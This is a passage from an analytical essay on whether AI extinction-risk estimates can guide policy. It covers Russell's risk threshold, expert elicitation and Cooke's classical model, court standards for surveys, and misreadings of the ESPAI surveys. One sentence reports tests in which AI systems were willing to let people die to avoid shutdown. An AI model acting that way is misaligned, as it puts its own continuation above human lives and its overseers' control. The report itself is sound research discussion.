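Allowing for a 10,000-fold error assumes that someone knows the error is no larger. An engineer can say how far off a gauge might be after comparing it with other gauges, but nobody has done anything similar for extinction estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an invented 80 percent chance of aliens landing within ten years. Even after dividing by 10,000, the yearly chance is about 800 times Russell's limit, yet nobody would start preparing for an invasion, because dividing an invented number provides no evidence for it.

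There is also some evidence of errors this large. AI Impacts discusses a 2023 finding by Karger and colleagues that one group gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower when the researchers first showed them examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked for answers as "1 in X". A shift of that size would use up almost all of Russell's margin, even starting from 1 percent a year.

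Grace doubts that the effect undermines her surveys. As far as she knows, researchers have seen it only once. Someone whose real estimate was one in a million, but who felt obliged to enter a whole percentage, would write 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would write 5. Many respondents also gave figures well above 5 percent, and it is unlikely that all of them meant a tiny number. If reflecting on rare events lowered people's estimates, respondents who had thought most about advanced AI should have given lower estimates than the others, but theirs were similar or slightly higher.

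These are good reasons to believe that respondents meant what they wrote, but weaker evidence that the risk is about that size. Grace adds that even if the effect proved real, it would remain unclear which format produced the more reliable answers. That is a reason not to dismiss the surveys outright, but it leaves an official who has only the surveys unable to tell which side of Russell's line the risk is on.

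Russell's testimony relied less on the estimates than the arithmetic does. He said he couldn't tell where the widely quoted figures came from, and described one, the economist Daron Acemoglu's 25 percent, as a best guess. Local News Matters reported that at a hearing in March 2026, OpenAI's lawyer attributed to him a risk of 1 to 3 percent a year over ten years and said it had no scientific basis. Over a decade that comes to between 10 and 26 percent, close to the range of figures Hinton and Amodei have given. Musk's side said Russell did not adopt such probabilities as his own. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), the judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California excluded the opinion that relied on them.

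Even without the estimates, Russell can argue that companies should have to prove that advanced AI is safe and benefits people, as he does in Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026). In the deposition, he also pointed to tests in which AI systems were willing to let people die to avoid a shutdown. Those tests justify concern but don't show how much. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. No forecast can settle that disagreement. Russell's best argument is that extinction is irreversible, whereas a government can lift a restriction that turns out to be unnecessary.

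### Whether the argument proves too much

A rule that developers must show an extinction risk below 1 in 100 million per year could block many technologies besides AI. Experience alone can't show that a risk is that low, because by a common statistical rule of thumb, 95 percent confidence would require about 300 million years without a catastrophe. Anyone who can tell a frightening story about a new technology could demand proof that its makers can't give.

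A project can meet a strict limit on risk when theory or a long natural record bounds the danger. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Physicists answered that cosmic rays had been causing collisions at least as energetic for billions of years without destroying the Earth. AI has no such record. Russell would say that this is why it fails the test, and a critic would reply that many useful inventions have no such record either.

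The survey results help a little in deciding which dangers to consider. A danger that more than a thousand researchers in the field give at least a 5 percent chance deserves attention ahead of one that a single alarmed outsider has thought up. The researchers may share a bias, but requiring this kind of support would still screen out most speculative scenarios.

The argument also depends on what a government does about the risk. Russell uses the risk from asteroids as his yardstick. Astronomers responded to that risk by searching the sky, and NASA reports having found every near-Earth asteroid as large as the one thought to have killed the dinosaurs. The search didn't restrict anyone. A small or badly measured risk can justify a precaution that imposes little burden, so the threshold argument supports the process rules in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* more easily than it supports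 a ban. Russell's limit leaves out what people would lose by giving up the technology, which could be a lot under a ban.

He told NDTV that governments should "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence". Limits on smaller harms would be easier to apply, since regulators could compare them with what happens. Extinction is harder, and he admitted to Handelsblatt that "safe" is hard to define for AI. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to validate a developer's decision, before release, that a risk is acceptable. If a legislature now set a legal limit of 1 in 100 million, a regulator could not tell which companies complied.

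## The argument for using only forecasts that pass a test

Officials often need a figure that nobody can measure in time, such as how poisonous a new chemical is to people or how long a leaking dam will hold. They ask experts to estimate it, and since the 1970s risk analysts have been working out when those estimates are good enough to use. Under such a standard, an official can use an estimate only if outsiders can inspect the method and someone has checked the experts' skill, and otherwise leaves the number out. Some people would hold AI forecasts to the same standard.

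### Morgan's conditions

M. Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University has interviewed experts about climate change, forests and the cost of small nuclear reactors. In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, published in 2014 in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, he argues that experts' probabilities can be a valuable addition to other evidence when a decision has to be made before the research is done, but are not a cheap replacement for that research.

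His first condition is that somebody must be able to predict the thing in question, which takes more than knowing the subject well. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a talk based on the paper, Morgan warns that the more an outcome depends on how people and societies behave, the more one should doubt that anyone can predict it. By that standard, it is reasonable to ask experts to forecast AI test scores a year from now. Whether companies will keep control of a superintelligence is a much worse question, because so much depends on what companies and governments do.

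Morgan also insists on numbers. Members of a committee advising the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) once wrote down the probabilities they attached to words proposed for its cancer guidelines. The lowest probability that each member counted as "likely" varied by a factor of about 10,000. This supports Hickman's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor that describing a risk in words causes problems too.

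Forecasts need safeguards against overconfidence. When people give a range that they are 98 percent sure contains the answer, the answer should fall outside it 2 percent of the time. In 21 studies with more than 10,000 questions, it fell outside more often. Physicists have also been overconfident. For over two decades, the recommended range for the speed of light excluded the value now accepted as best.

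Morgan's remedy is a slow interview. People who start from a best guess tend to stay too close to it, so he asks for the extremes first and the best estimate last. In his example, a colleague says the drive to the airport takes 45 minutes at most. The colleague is asked whether it has ever taken longer, remembers a 60-minute trip and a missed flight, and raises the maximum to 65. Morgan often brings a junior researcher who has just reviewed the literature and can point out work that contradicts an answer. He also tests and rewrites the questions several times beforehand.

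He chooses experts to cover every major school of thought rather than to form a representative sample, as a pollster would. ESPAI, a questionnaire sent to thousands of researchers, is closer to a poll. He generally prefers to show the experts' answers side by side, because they hold different theories and an average of their answers may match nobody's view.

### Cooke's classical model

A careful interview can still produce a bad answer. In 1988, the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed that analysts should also test experts with questions from the experts' own field, a method known as the classical model. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, explain that the analyst must know the answers to these questions, or be about to learn them, while the experts must not. General-knowledge questions are unsuitable because experts answer them no better than other people,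 and their scores don't predict how well they do in their own field.

For each question the expert gives three figures. The true answer should have a 5 percent chance of falling below the lowest, a 50 percent chance of falling below the middle one, and a 95 percent chance of falling below the highest. These figures divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, the intervals will contain about 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the true answers.

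The analyst counts how many answers fell in each interval. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, measures the mismatch as 2N × Σ s ln(s/p), where N is the number of questions, s is the share of answers in an interval and p is the share expected there. A standard chi-square table, with three degrees of freedom, then gives the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. That probability is the calibration score, and a score near 0 is poor.

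An expert could score well on calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the analyst also calculates an information score. It is Σ p ln(p/r), averaged over the questions, where p is the probability assigned to an interval and r is the share of the scale that the interval covers. The scale runs from the lowest to the highest of the experts' figures and the true answer, plus a margin at each end. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores.

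Suppose two experts answer ten questions, each on a scale from 0 to 100. To keep the arithmetic simple, each expert gives the same three figures for every question. The true answers are 28, 35, 43, 46, 49, 52, 55, 58, 68 and 81.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Figures given (5%, 50%, 95%) | 25, 50, 75 | 40, 50, 60 |
| True answers outside the range | 1 | 4 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.10 |
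| Information score | 0.37 | 1.15 |
| Product of the two scores | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Share of the weight | 68% | 32% |

B's information score is three times A's because B gives narrower ranges, but B still gets less than half of A's weight. In real studies, information scores typically differ by a factor of about three, while calibration scores can differ by a factor of thousands or more, so forecasters can't make up for bad calibration by giving narrow ranges.

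The analyst also sets a minimum calibration score, below which experts get no weight, choosing the minimum that makes the combined forecast score best on the same questions. Dropping B would not help here, because the two experts' combined range misses only one answer, the same as A's, and is slightly narrower.

B would do worse if only misses counted. Colson and Cooke calculate that an expert whose 90 percent ranges are sound would miss three or more answers out of ten 7 percent of the time, four or more 1 percent of the time, and five or more 0.2 percent of the time. B does better on Cooke's score because it also depends on whether the errors lean one way, and B's don't. If four answers had landed above B's range, four in its upper half and two in its lower half, the calibration score would have been about 0.006. An AI forecaster who is repeatedly surprised by fast progress would lose points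 in the same way.

Expert B would compare well with most real experts. Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, most of which used about ten test questions. Only 87 of the roughly 320 experts, all established in their fields, had a calibration score above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. In a review of six other panels, experts' rankings of one another matched experience and publications but not accuracy. Legislators therefore have good reason to be careful about preferring one famous scientist's extinction probability to another's.

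### How regulators have used it

Cooke's list of the model's applications includes reports from a joint project of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the European Commission on the uncertainty in computer programs that estimate the consequences of a reactor accident. In 2017 the US National Academies recommended the model for work on the social cost of carbon, which is a dollar estimate of the damage from emissions. American agencies have used that estimate to weigh the costs and benefits of regulations. *Review of SEE guidelines* notes that the European Food Safety Authority's guideline covers the model as one of three methods.

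Colson and Cooke describe research, funded by the EPA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, on species that ships had carried into the Great Lakes after the St. Lawrence Seaway opened. The savings in shipping costs were easy to calculate, but nobody could observe what the lakes would have been worth without those species. Researchers asked nine experts 13 test questions about fishing, wildlife watching and water costs in 2006, before federal agencies had published the figures. They also asked 41 questions about quantities that nobody could observe.

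Among the nine experts, the best calibration score was 0.45 and the worst was near one in a billion. Only two experts received any weight. The weighted combination scored 0.93, against 0.04 for an equal average of all nine, but it had an advantage because the analysts had chosen its weights using the same questions. The combined estimate of the damage was $138 million a year. Most of that was a $106 million loss to sport fishing, which had a 5 percent chance of exceeding $800 million. An official could see both the estimate and how uncertain it was.

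### What courts ask of a survey

American judges have a different set of tests, meant for surveys. The Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), written jointly with the National Academies, advises judges on technical evidence. In its chapter on surveys, Diamond, Kugler and Druckman (2025), in *Reference Guide on Survey Research*, set out what a party should be able to show, whether the judge is deciding on admission under Rule 702 or on how much weight to give the results:

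- **Population.** The survey must describe the people whose views matter to the dispute. A survey of the wrong people is irrelevant, however well run.
- **Sampling.** The party must explain how it found respondents and who was left out. In a trademark case over running shoes, a survey taken at running events reached unusually knowledgeable buyers, so it probably overstated how many people would recognize the design.
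- **Non-response.** The party should report the response rate and consider whether those who didn't answer would have answered differently.
- **Questions.** They must be clear, precise and free of bias. Respondents should not know who is paying for the survey or why.

If these tests were applied to AI forecasts, Müller and Bostrom's overall figure of 18 percent would have trouble passing because it depended heavily on which groups responded. Non-response would also be a concern for ESPAI.

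Courts have used surveys of scientists, mostly to find out whether a technique is generally accepted. Judges concluded that the polygraph wasn't generally accepted, partly because several surveys of experts disagreed. Diamond and colleagues say such surveys must collect answers about the relevant issue from a representative group of recognized experts. A survey of machine learning researchers could meet that standard on whether a training method works, but a lawyer could fairly ask who the recognized experts on human extinction are.

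Even a perfect survey can fail to predict what people will do. Diamond and colleagues imagine a poll, taken just before September 11, 2001, that asked Americans whether they would volunteer for military service if Washington were bombed. The poll could have recorded their predictions accurately and still been badly wrong about what they did. Diamond and colleagues add that answers about situations far removed from reality are unlikely to be accurate predictions. They were writing about people forecasting their own behavior, but researchers forecasting a machine unlike any that exists are in no better position.

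The courts' criteria and Cooke's model therefore test different claims. Nine ecologists chosen for their knowledge could not show what ecologists in general think, and a representative sample of ecologists could still be bad at estimating fish catches. If a bill's findings state that many researchers fear a catastrophe, its sponsors need a survey that a court would accept. If the findings state that a catastrophe has a 5 percent chance of happening, the sponsors need evidence that the forecasters can estimate such probabilities, which a high response rate does not provide.

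### Whether skill on test questions carries over

Cooke's model assumes that experts who do well on the test questions will also do well on the questions they were hired to answer. Analysts have rarely been able to check this. The true answers to those questions later became known in only two of the 45 studies completed by 2006, and in none of the 33 newer studies.

Researchers have instead set aside some of the test questions, calculated the weights from the rest, and scored the combined forecast on the questions they set aside. The weighted combination beat an equal average in 26 of the 33 newer studies. If weighting made no difference, a result that lopsided would happen about one time in a thousand. So some experts are better than others, at least on similar questions. But the questions set aside came from the same set, so this method doesn't test Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that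 skill may not carry over to a different kind of event.

The model's supporters concede part of this. Cooke has written that expert judgment suits questions such as how toxic a new substance is to humans, which could in principle be measured and resembles measurements in other animals, but not subjects with no relevant science or measurements, such as the behavior of a god. *Structured expert judgment* (Curry, 2015) quotes Willy Aspinall, a volcanologist who used the method to advise the British government. He thinks that for broad questions with many unknowns, such as the climate in 50 years, the method can settle small parts of the question and expose gaps in knowledge.

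*Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, a 2024 paper on rising seas, offers a stronger defense. It concludes that risk analysis has always dealt with rare disasters, poor data and untested models, and that people who plead "deep uncertainty" fall back on unstructured guessing. This is a fair answer to anyone who would replace tested experts with untested ones. But volcanoes have erupted before and reactor parts have failure records, so experts on them could be tested.

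Some knowledge may not fit into a single probability. *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists’ uncertainty about climate change?* raises this problem, citing work in decision theory. A researcher who can say only that the chance of losing control of AI is between 1 and 30 percent would have to invent a figure to answer a survey that asks for one number.

Analysts could still test AI forecasters on questions that resolve sooner. Cooke's model needs questions like the one the LEAP panel answered about software tasks at the end of 2026. Analysts could ask the panelists for ranges on dozens of these and weight each panelist by their score. So far, Sarma and colleagues find, the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to judge calibration, and no independent group has validated the influential models. Good scores would justify using the panel's forecasts of AI abilities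 a year or two ahead, but not its catastrophe estimates.

Testing also takes a lot of resources. Hanea and Nane call the method "fairly demanding" in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, and EFSA's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* makes a similar point about formal elicitation in general. Almost all of the 33 studies involved meeting the experts in person. Experts whom the World Health Organization consulted remotely did worse, which may be a warning for anyone hoping to add test questions to an online survey of thousands.

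### Experts who receive no weight

The Great Lakes researchers gave seven of their nine experts a weight of zero. In 13 of the 33 newer studies, the most commonly used version of the model gave weight to only one expert. A legislature that received such a result might mistake one person's judgment for a panel's.

Cooke replies that the analyst hasn't rejected the other experts. Their answers often add nothing to the best expert's, or only widen the range. In the Great Lakes study, averaging all nine experts equally gave similar middle estimates but ranges about a third wider. Equal weighting also lets badly calibrated experts sway the result.

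That defense works better for forecasts about fish than for forecasts about AI catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median extinction estimate was about eight times the superforecasters'. If superforecasters did better on short-range test questions, weighting by score could give the experts' view no weight, even if their reasons for worry had little to do with those questions. The same could just as easily happen to the superforecasters if the experts scored higher. An analyst can limit the damage by publishing every expert's answers and scores next to the combined figure, as Morgan's preference for showing the full range suggests. An official could then see whose forecasts had received no weight and what those people were worried about.

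## What the AI surveys asked and what they are cited for

Unlike Cooke's model, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) gives every respondent's answer the same weight. The paper on the 2016 survey was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017, according to AI Impacts, and journalists and campaigners have widely quoted the later surveys. Some journalists and campaigners have misreported what the respondents said, as have some of the survey's critics.

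### How the 2023 survey arrived at its dates

In October 2023 Katja Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 researchers, everyone it could reach who had recently published at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The team paid participants, and 2,778 researchers (15 percent) took part. A 2025 survey of AI researchers that was about 50 percent larger had a response rate of 4 percent.

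In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues put most questions to a random fraction of the respondents, to cover more topics without lengthening the questionnaire. They report that 1,714 people gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 for full automation of labor (FAOL).

Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The analysts fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three answers. This gave a smooth curve, rising from zero toward 100 percent, for the person's probability that HLMI will be feasible by a given year. The analysts then averaged the curves year by year. The average reaches 10 percent in 2027 and 50 percent in 2047.

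2047 is the year in which the respondents' averaged curve reaches a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), not the date that the middle respondent gave. The curve would also have stood at 50 percent that year if half of the respondents had been certain of HLMI by 2047 and the other half certain that it would take longer. The narrow band around the curve in the published graph is easy to mistake for agreement. Grace and colleagues warn that the band is narrower than in 2022 because more people answered, and that the individual forecasts had not converged.

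The format of the question strongly affected the answers. Respondents who named years put the 50 percent point 17 years away, in 2040, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away, in 2057. The team has found the same pattern in every survey since 2016. The surveys can still be compared because each one used both formats. Even the 34-year figure was shorter than the 37 years that both formats together had produced in 2022, so researchers had moved their dates earlier. But nobody can say which format comes closer to what researchers believe.

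The wording of the question mattered even more. The average forecast for FAOL reached 50 percent only in 2116, 69 years later than for HLMI, even though machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or come very close. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates are so far apart. They point out that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue undisrupted. The FAOL question also came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name one of the last jobs that machines could take over. Thinking about a particular job that is hard to automate may well have led people to give later dates.

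The FAOL date has also been less stable. It was 2136 in the 2016 survey, 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023, while the HLMI date was 2061, 2060 and 2047. AI Impacts announced that the expected time to human-level performance had dropped by one to five decades within a year, a range that covered both questions.

Even careful readers can mix up the definitions. The review by Sarma and colleagues cites the 69-year gap but defines HLMI in the words of a questionnaire that Müller and Bostrom sent out a decade earlier. Anyone who relies on that definition will think that researchers expected a much easier milestone by 2047 than the one in the survey question.

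The date also depends on how an analyst combines the curves. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (AI Impacts, December 2024), Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 survey answers using different choices. According to *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, he released his code, so anyone can try other choices.

He chose to take the median of the curves in each year instead of the average. Suppose three researchers give HLMI a 90, 40 and 35 percent chance by 2050. The average is 55 percent, which makes HLMI more likely than not by then, but the median is only 40 percent. Neither method is wrong. The average gives more influence to people with extreme views, and whether that is good depends on whether they are careless or well informed.

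Adamczewski also merged the HLMI and FAOL answers into one curve. Publishing two dates had let people pick one, and he found that they had mostly picked HLMI. The merged curve reaches a 50 percent probability later than the HLMI curve. The type of curve he fitted to each person's answers made little difference. The answers to ESPAI 2023 don't show whether a question about tasks or one about occupations is the better measure, so a legislator who wants a single date from the survey has to decide.

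Grace's team has since run the survey again. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 results under the description "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Anyone who still cites 2047 as what researchers expect is citing their opinions from October 2023. The page also calls the 2024 survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, although it lists 2,778 respondents for 2023. That claim was probably left over from a description of the earlier survey.

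### What the survey asked about extinction

In 2023 nearly every respondent answered two questions that mentioned human extinction. The first asked them to assume that HLMI will exist and to divide 100 percent among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent received one of three versions of the second question at random. All three asked for the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but differed in the cause or the period.

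| Question | Answers in 2022 | Answers in 2023 | Median in 2023 | Gave 10% or more in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run effect of HLMI is "extremely bad" | 559 | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 149 | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 162 | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | not asked | 655 | 5% | 41% |

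The median in the third row is twice that in the second, even though losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause the catastrophe in the second row and so can't be more likely. This is partly because people like round numbers. Hardly anyone gave a figure between 5 and 10 percent, so when the share answering 10 percent or more rose from 47 percent in the second row to 51 percent in the third, the median jumped from 5 to 10. A gap of four percentage points between two random groups of this size could easily be chance. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called it a very large survey full of contradictions, but this one may be only a small difference that the median magnified.

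Quoting a median of this kind is risky for the same reason. "The typical researcher gives a 10 percent chance" and "the typical researcher gives a 5 percent chance" sound like different opinions, but here they could describe nearly the same set of answers.

Grace and colleagues write in one place in their paper that between 41 and 51 percent of respondents gave "a greater than 10%" chance, and in another that they gave "at least 10%". Only the second can be right, because if 51 percent had given more than 10 percent on the control question, the median would have been above 10 percent.

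### "Half of AI researchers"

In March 2023 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the advocacy group Center for Humane Technology, said in their talk *The AI Dilemma* that half of AI researchers believe there is a 10 percent or greater chance that humans will go extinct from our inability to control AI. The claim spread quickly. It comes from the 2022 survey, which had 738 respondents, 17 percent of the people contacted.

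The mention of control suggests that the claim comes from the question in the third row of the table. In 2022, 162 people answered that question, and their median answer was 10 percent, so at least half of them gave 10 percent or more. The claim therefore rests on the answers of about 80 people. It describes AI researchers in general, although five out of six of the people contacted did not reply. Even if the nonrespondents held the same views, a random sample of 162 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points on the share who gave 10 percent or more.

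The talk also mentioned only extinction, although the question covered extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The omission matters because people could survive without any control over their future, and that outcome has different causes from extinction. In its account of the survey's weaknesses, AI Impacts notes that some respondents wrote in outcomes other than extinction, and that some evidence suggests literal extinction makes up only a small part of the probability. Grace chose the broader wording because the team cared about any outcome that would effectively end humanity. She warns that calling the result a "risk of extinction" can mislead.

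That same month Harris and Raskin published an essay in The New York Times with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. They were more careful there, referring to half of "those surveyed" and keeping the disempowerment clause. But they described the respondents as more than 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading AI companies. Over 700 people took the survey, but far fewer were asked the question, and Grace's team had chosen participants for publishing at two conferences, not for working at leading companies.

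A different result from 2022 could lead a writer to a nearly identical claim, that "half of researchers see a 10 percent chance of extinction". That year, 48 percent of the people who answered the long-run question gave at least 10 percent to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". To make the claim, a writer would have to treat the example in brackets as the whole category and leave out the assumption that HLMI will exist. In 2023, when nearly five times as many people answered the same question, the share fell to 38 percent and the average probability fell from 14 to 9 percent. Anyone who repeated the 48 percent figure after January 2024 was passing over a newer and much larger sample.

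Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* opens with the claim that the leading AI scientists give a 5 percent chance of AI becoming uncontrollable and wiping out humanity. This combines two survey questions. The 5 percent was the median answer to one, while loss of control came from another, which had a median of 10 percent. The headline also presents the median as a shared estimate, though many respondents answered far below 5 percent and many far above it.

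Some of the errors made the result look milder. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* calls the 5 percent figure a mean. The mean for that question was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), because a minority gave very high numbers. TIME's article *Katja Grace* misreports another question. It states that researchers "all agree" on the need to prioritize AI safety research, but 70 percent of respondents wanted society to prioritize it more than it does now.

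Across the three versions of the extinction question in 2023, about 1,230 of 2,637 respondents gave 10 percent or more. It is therefore accurate to write that just under half of the AI researchers who answered a 2023 survey gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. That is still alarming. The slogan's main faults are the missing disempowerment clause and the unstated assumption that people who didn't answer think the same way.

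That assumption is easier to defend for the 5 percent median than for the claim about 10 percent. People who had discussed the social effects of smarter-than-human machines no more than a few times also had a median of 5 percent, so enthusiasts for AI safety did not produce that figure. But Grace's check doesn't show what share of those people gave 10 percent or more.

Surveys of other researchers have found weaker or less specific concerns. A 2019 survey asked the same long-run question, and the median for "extremely bad" was 2 percent. In a 2022 survey of people who publish on computational linguistics, 36 percent agreed it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. People who came to a public event at Harvard gave a much higher median, in the 40 to 60 percent range, when they answered a question adapted from ESPAI before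 the event. The paper on the event attributes much of the difference to who chose to attend. Because results vary with who is surveyed, a claim about what "researchers" think should specify which researchers.

An account of the surveys should also include the answers that suggest less concern about AI. In 2023, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, 55 percent answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". An opponent of regulation could quote both figures and omit that nearly half of the respondents who thought good outcomes more likely still gave at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad one.

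### What the critics got right and wrong

Some critics noticed that only 149 or 162 people, depending on the question, had answered the extinction questions in 2022. With a 17 percent response rate, Grace's team must have contacted about 4,300 people, so these critics took the real response rate to be between 3 and 4 percent, as if hundreds of respondents had seen the questions and refused to answer.

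But most respondents never saw the questions, because the software picked at random who would receive each one. Suppose a teacher with 100 students asks 25 of them, chosen at random, about homework and all 25 answer. The result is less precise than if all 100 had answered, but nobody has refused, and the 25 don't differ systematically from the rest. The critics treated people who had never received a question as people who had declined it, which is roughly the reverse of the campaigners' mistake of applying a small group's views to a whole profession.

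In *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology*, published by AI Impacts, Grace reports that in the 2023 survey, an average of 96 percent of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, and even the most skipped question had a 90 percent response rate. Of the people who answered anything, 95 percent reached the end. She also considers a worst case, in which the 5 percent who left early were the least worried people in the survey and the least worried 5 percent of the rest skipped the second extinction question. The true medians would then be the answers now at the 47.5th and 45th percentiles, which are both still 5 percent.

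This answer is convincing for 2023 but less so for 2022, the year the slogan comes from, when only 73 percent of respondents finished the survey. If those who dropped out were less worried about AI than those who finished, the share giving 10 percent or more would be too high. Random assignment can't fix that, because it only makes the groups that received different questions similar to each other.

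Other objections don't rest on a misreading. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) who declined to take part, objects that respondents had to assume that HLMI will be built. This is true of the long-run question, but the three versions of the second question were about future AI advances in general, and their medians were the same as the long-run question's or higher. His doubt that most respondents carried out a careful risk analysis is harder to answer, because nobody asked them to justify their numbers.

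Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it because the questions never specified how AI would cause extinction. The omission is defensible, since naming one mechanism would exclude the others, but it means that two people who both answered 10 percent may have been thinking of different events.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, didn't respond to her invitation to take the survey. She suspected that junior people, who get less email, were more likely to answer. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to how respondents rated extremely bad outcomes. But Mitchell also pointed out, correctly, that the survey left out the main AI ethics conferences, so its results can't be taken to represent the researchers who publish there.

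When Grace announced the results of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) in a forum post, a commenter raised the most general worry, that researchers who aren't concerned about AI may not have opened the survey at all. The team has some evidence against a large effect. The invitation didn't mention risk, and only about 15 percent of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. Women and people who had studied in Asia were less likely to respond. The women who did respond gave less extreme forecasts, good or bad. The respondents who had studied in Asia gave higher risk figures, so correcting for their low response rate would raise the medians. This evidence doesn't rule out the bias the commenter described, but it limits how large that bias could be.

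Critics also point out that Open Philanthropy, which has funded work on AI's existential risks, helped pay for the survey. Grace answers that a team wanting inflated numbers would be unlikely to spend about $100,000 on payments to attract researchers who don't care about the subject. That seems right, but the funding is still a reason to check the wording of the questions, which the team publishes.

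### A forecast of votes, published as a probability

The people who run a survey sometimes misdescribe it. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked panelists what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. The institute reported the answers as the probability of each scenario.

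The share of panelists expected to call progress rapid can be very different from the probability that progress will be rapid. A panel of 100 people might all expect progress to land between the moderate and rapid descriptions, and predict that 25 panelists will call it rapid and 75 will call it moderate. Each would then answer 25 percent, even though none of them thinks there is any chance that progress will clearly be rapid.

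Members of a second hypothetical panel think there is a one-in-four chance that progress will be so fast that everybody calls it rapid, and a three-in-four chance that nobody will. Their expected share is again 25 percent, because a quarter of 100 votes plus three quarters of none is 25. Only in this panel does the figure equal the probability of rapid progress.

Real panels would fall in between. If members think there is a 10 percent chance of unmistakably rapid progress and a 90 percent chance of an ambiguous result that 20 out of 100 people would call rapid, they should answer 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20, or 28 percent. A reader who took that as the probability of unmistakably rapid progress would nearly triple the panel's estimate of 10 percent. The published number doesn't show which of these panels produced it.

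The question also asks only for the best match, so a panelist could vote for "rapid" when progress has fallen well short of that description but is closer to it than to the other two. A vote for "rapid" therefore doesn't confirm that the things described have happened.

The institute revised its text after critics pointed out the mistake. The panel's later AGI question avoids the problem because it has a yes-or-no outcome, so the answer is a probability, though only the probability that a majority of the panel will agree that AGI exists.

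### A finding about methods, cited as a date

People who expect AI progress to be slow also misuse surveys. For a 2025 report on the future of AI research, the AAAI surveyed researchers. Of those who answered, 76 percent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches (using the same methods with more computing power and data) would yield AGI. Skeptics have cited this figure as if three quarters of researchers had said AGI is a long way off.

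The question didn't mention a date, so respondents who doubted that current approaches would succeed did not necessarily expect AGI later than those who thought they would. For example, a researcher who expected AGI by 2032 through a new method would have answered "very unlikely", while one who expected bigger versions of current systems to succeed in 2080 would have answered "likely".

People who doubt that scaling is enough probably tend to expect later dates, since they have to allow time for someone to come up with a new idea. The 76 percent figure is therefore weak evidence about timing. How weak depends on how long respondents thought a new idea would take, which they weren't asked. It also depends on what they counted as a current approach, because companies change their methods every year and respondents couldn't have judged methods that came later.

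A legislator could fairly cite the finding against a company that promises to reach AGI just by building larger data centers, as long as "current" is taken to mean current when the researchers answered. ESPAI is a better source for a date because it asked for one, but a researcher could have answered 2040 there and still been among the 76 percent.

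## How accurate AI forecasts have been

In the 2023 ESPAI survey, researchers also estimated when AI would be able to do each of 39 narrower tasks, from folding laundry to winning a mathematics competition. AI can now do some of them, so anyone can compare those estimates with what happened. Forecasts from tournaments and panels are easier to check, because the organizers usually decide in advance how to settle each question.

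### Seven tasks from the 2023 survey

About 250 respondents gave dates for each task, and Grace and colleagues combined the answers as they did for HLMI. They told respondents to call a task feasible if one of the best-funded labs could get an AI to do it in less than a year, even if the lab would choose not to. Someone scoring the forecasts can therefore accept indirect evidence that a task was feasible. But the definition also makes a forecast hard to prove wrong, because a lab might have been able to do something it never tried.

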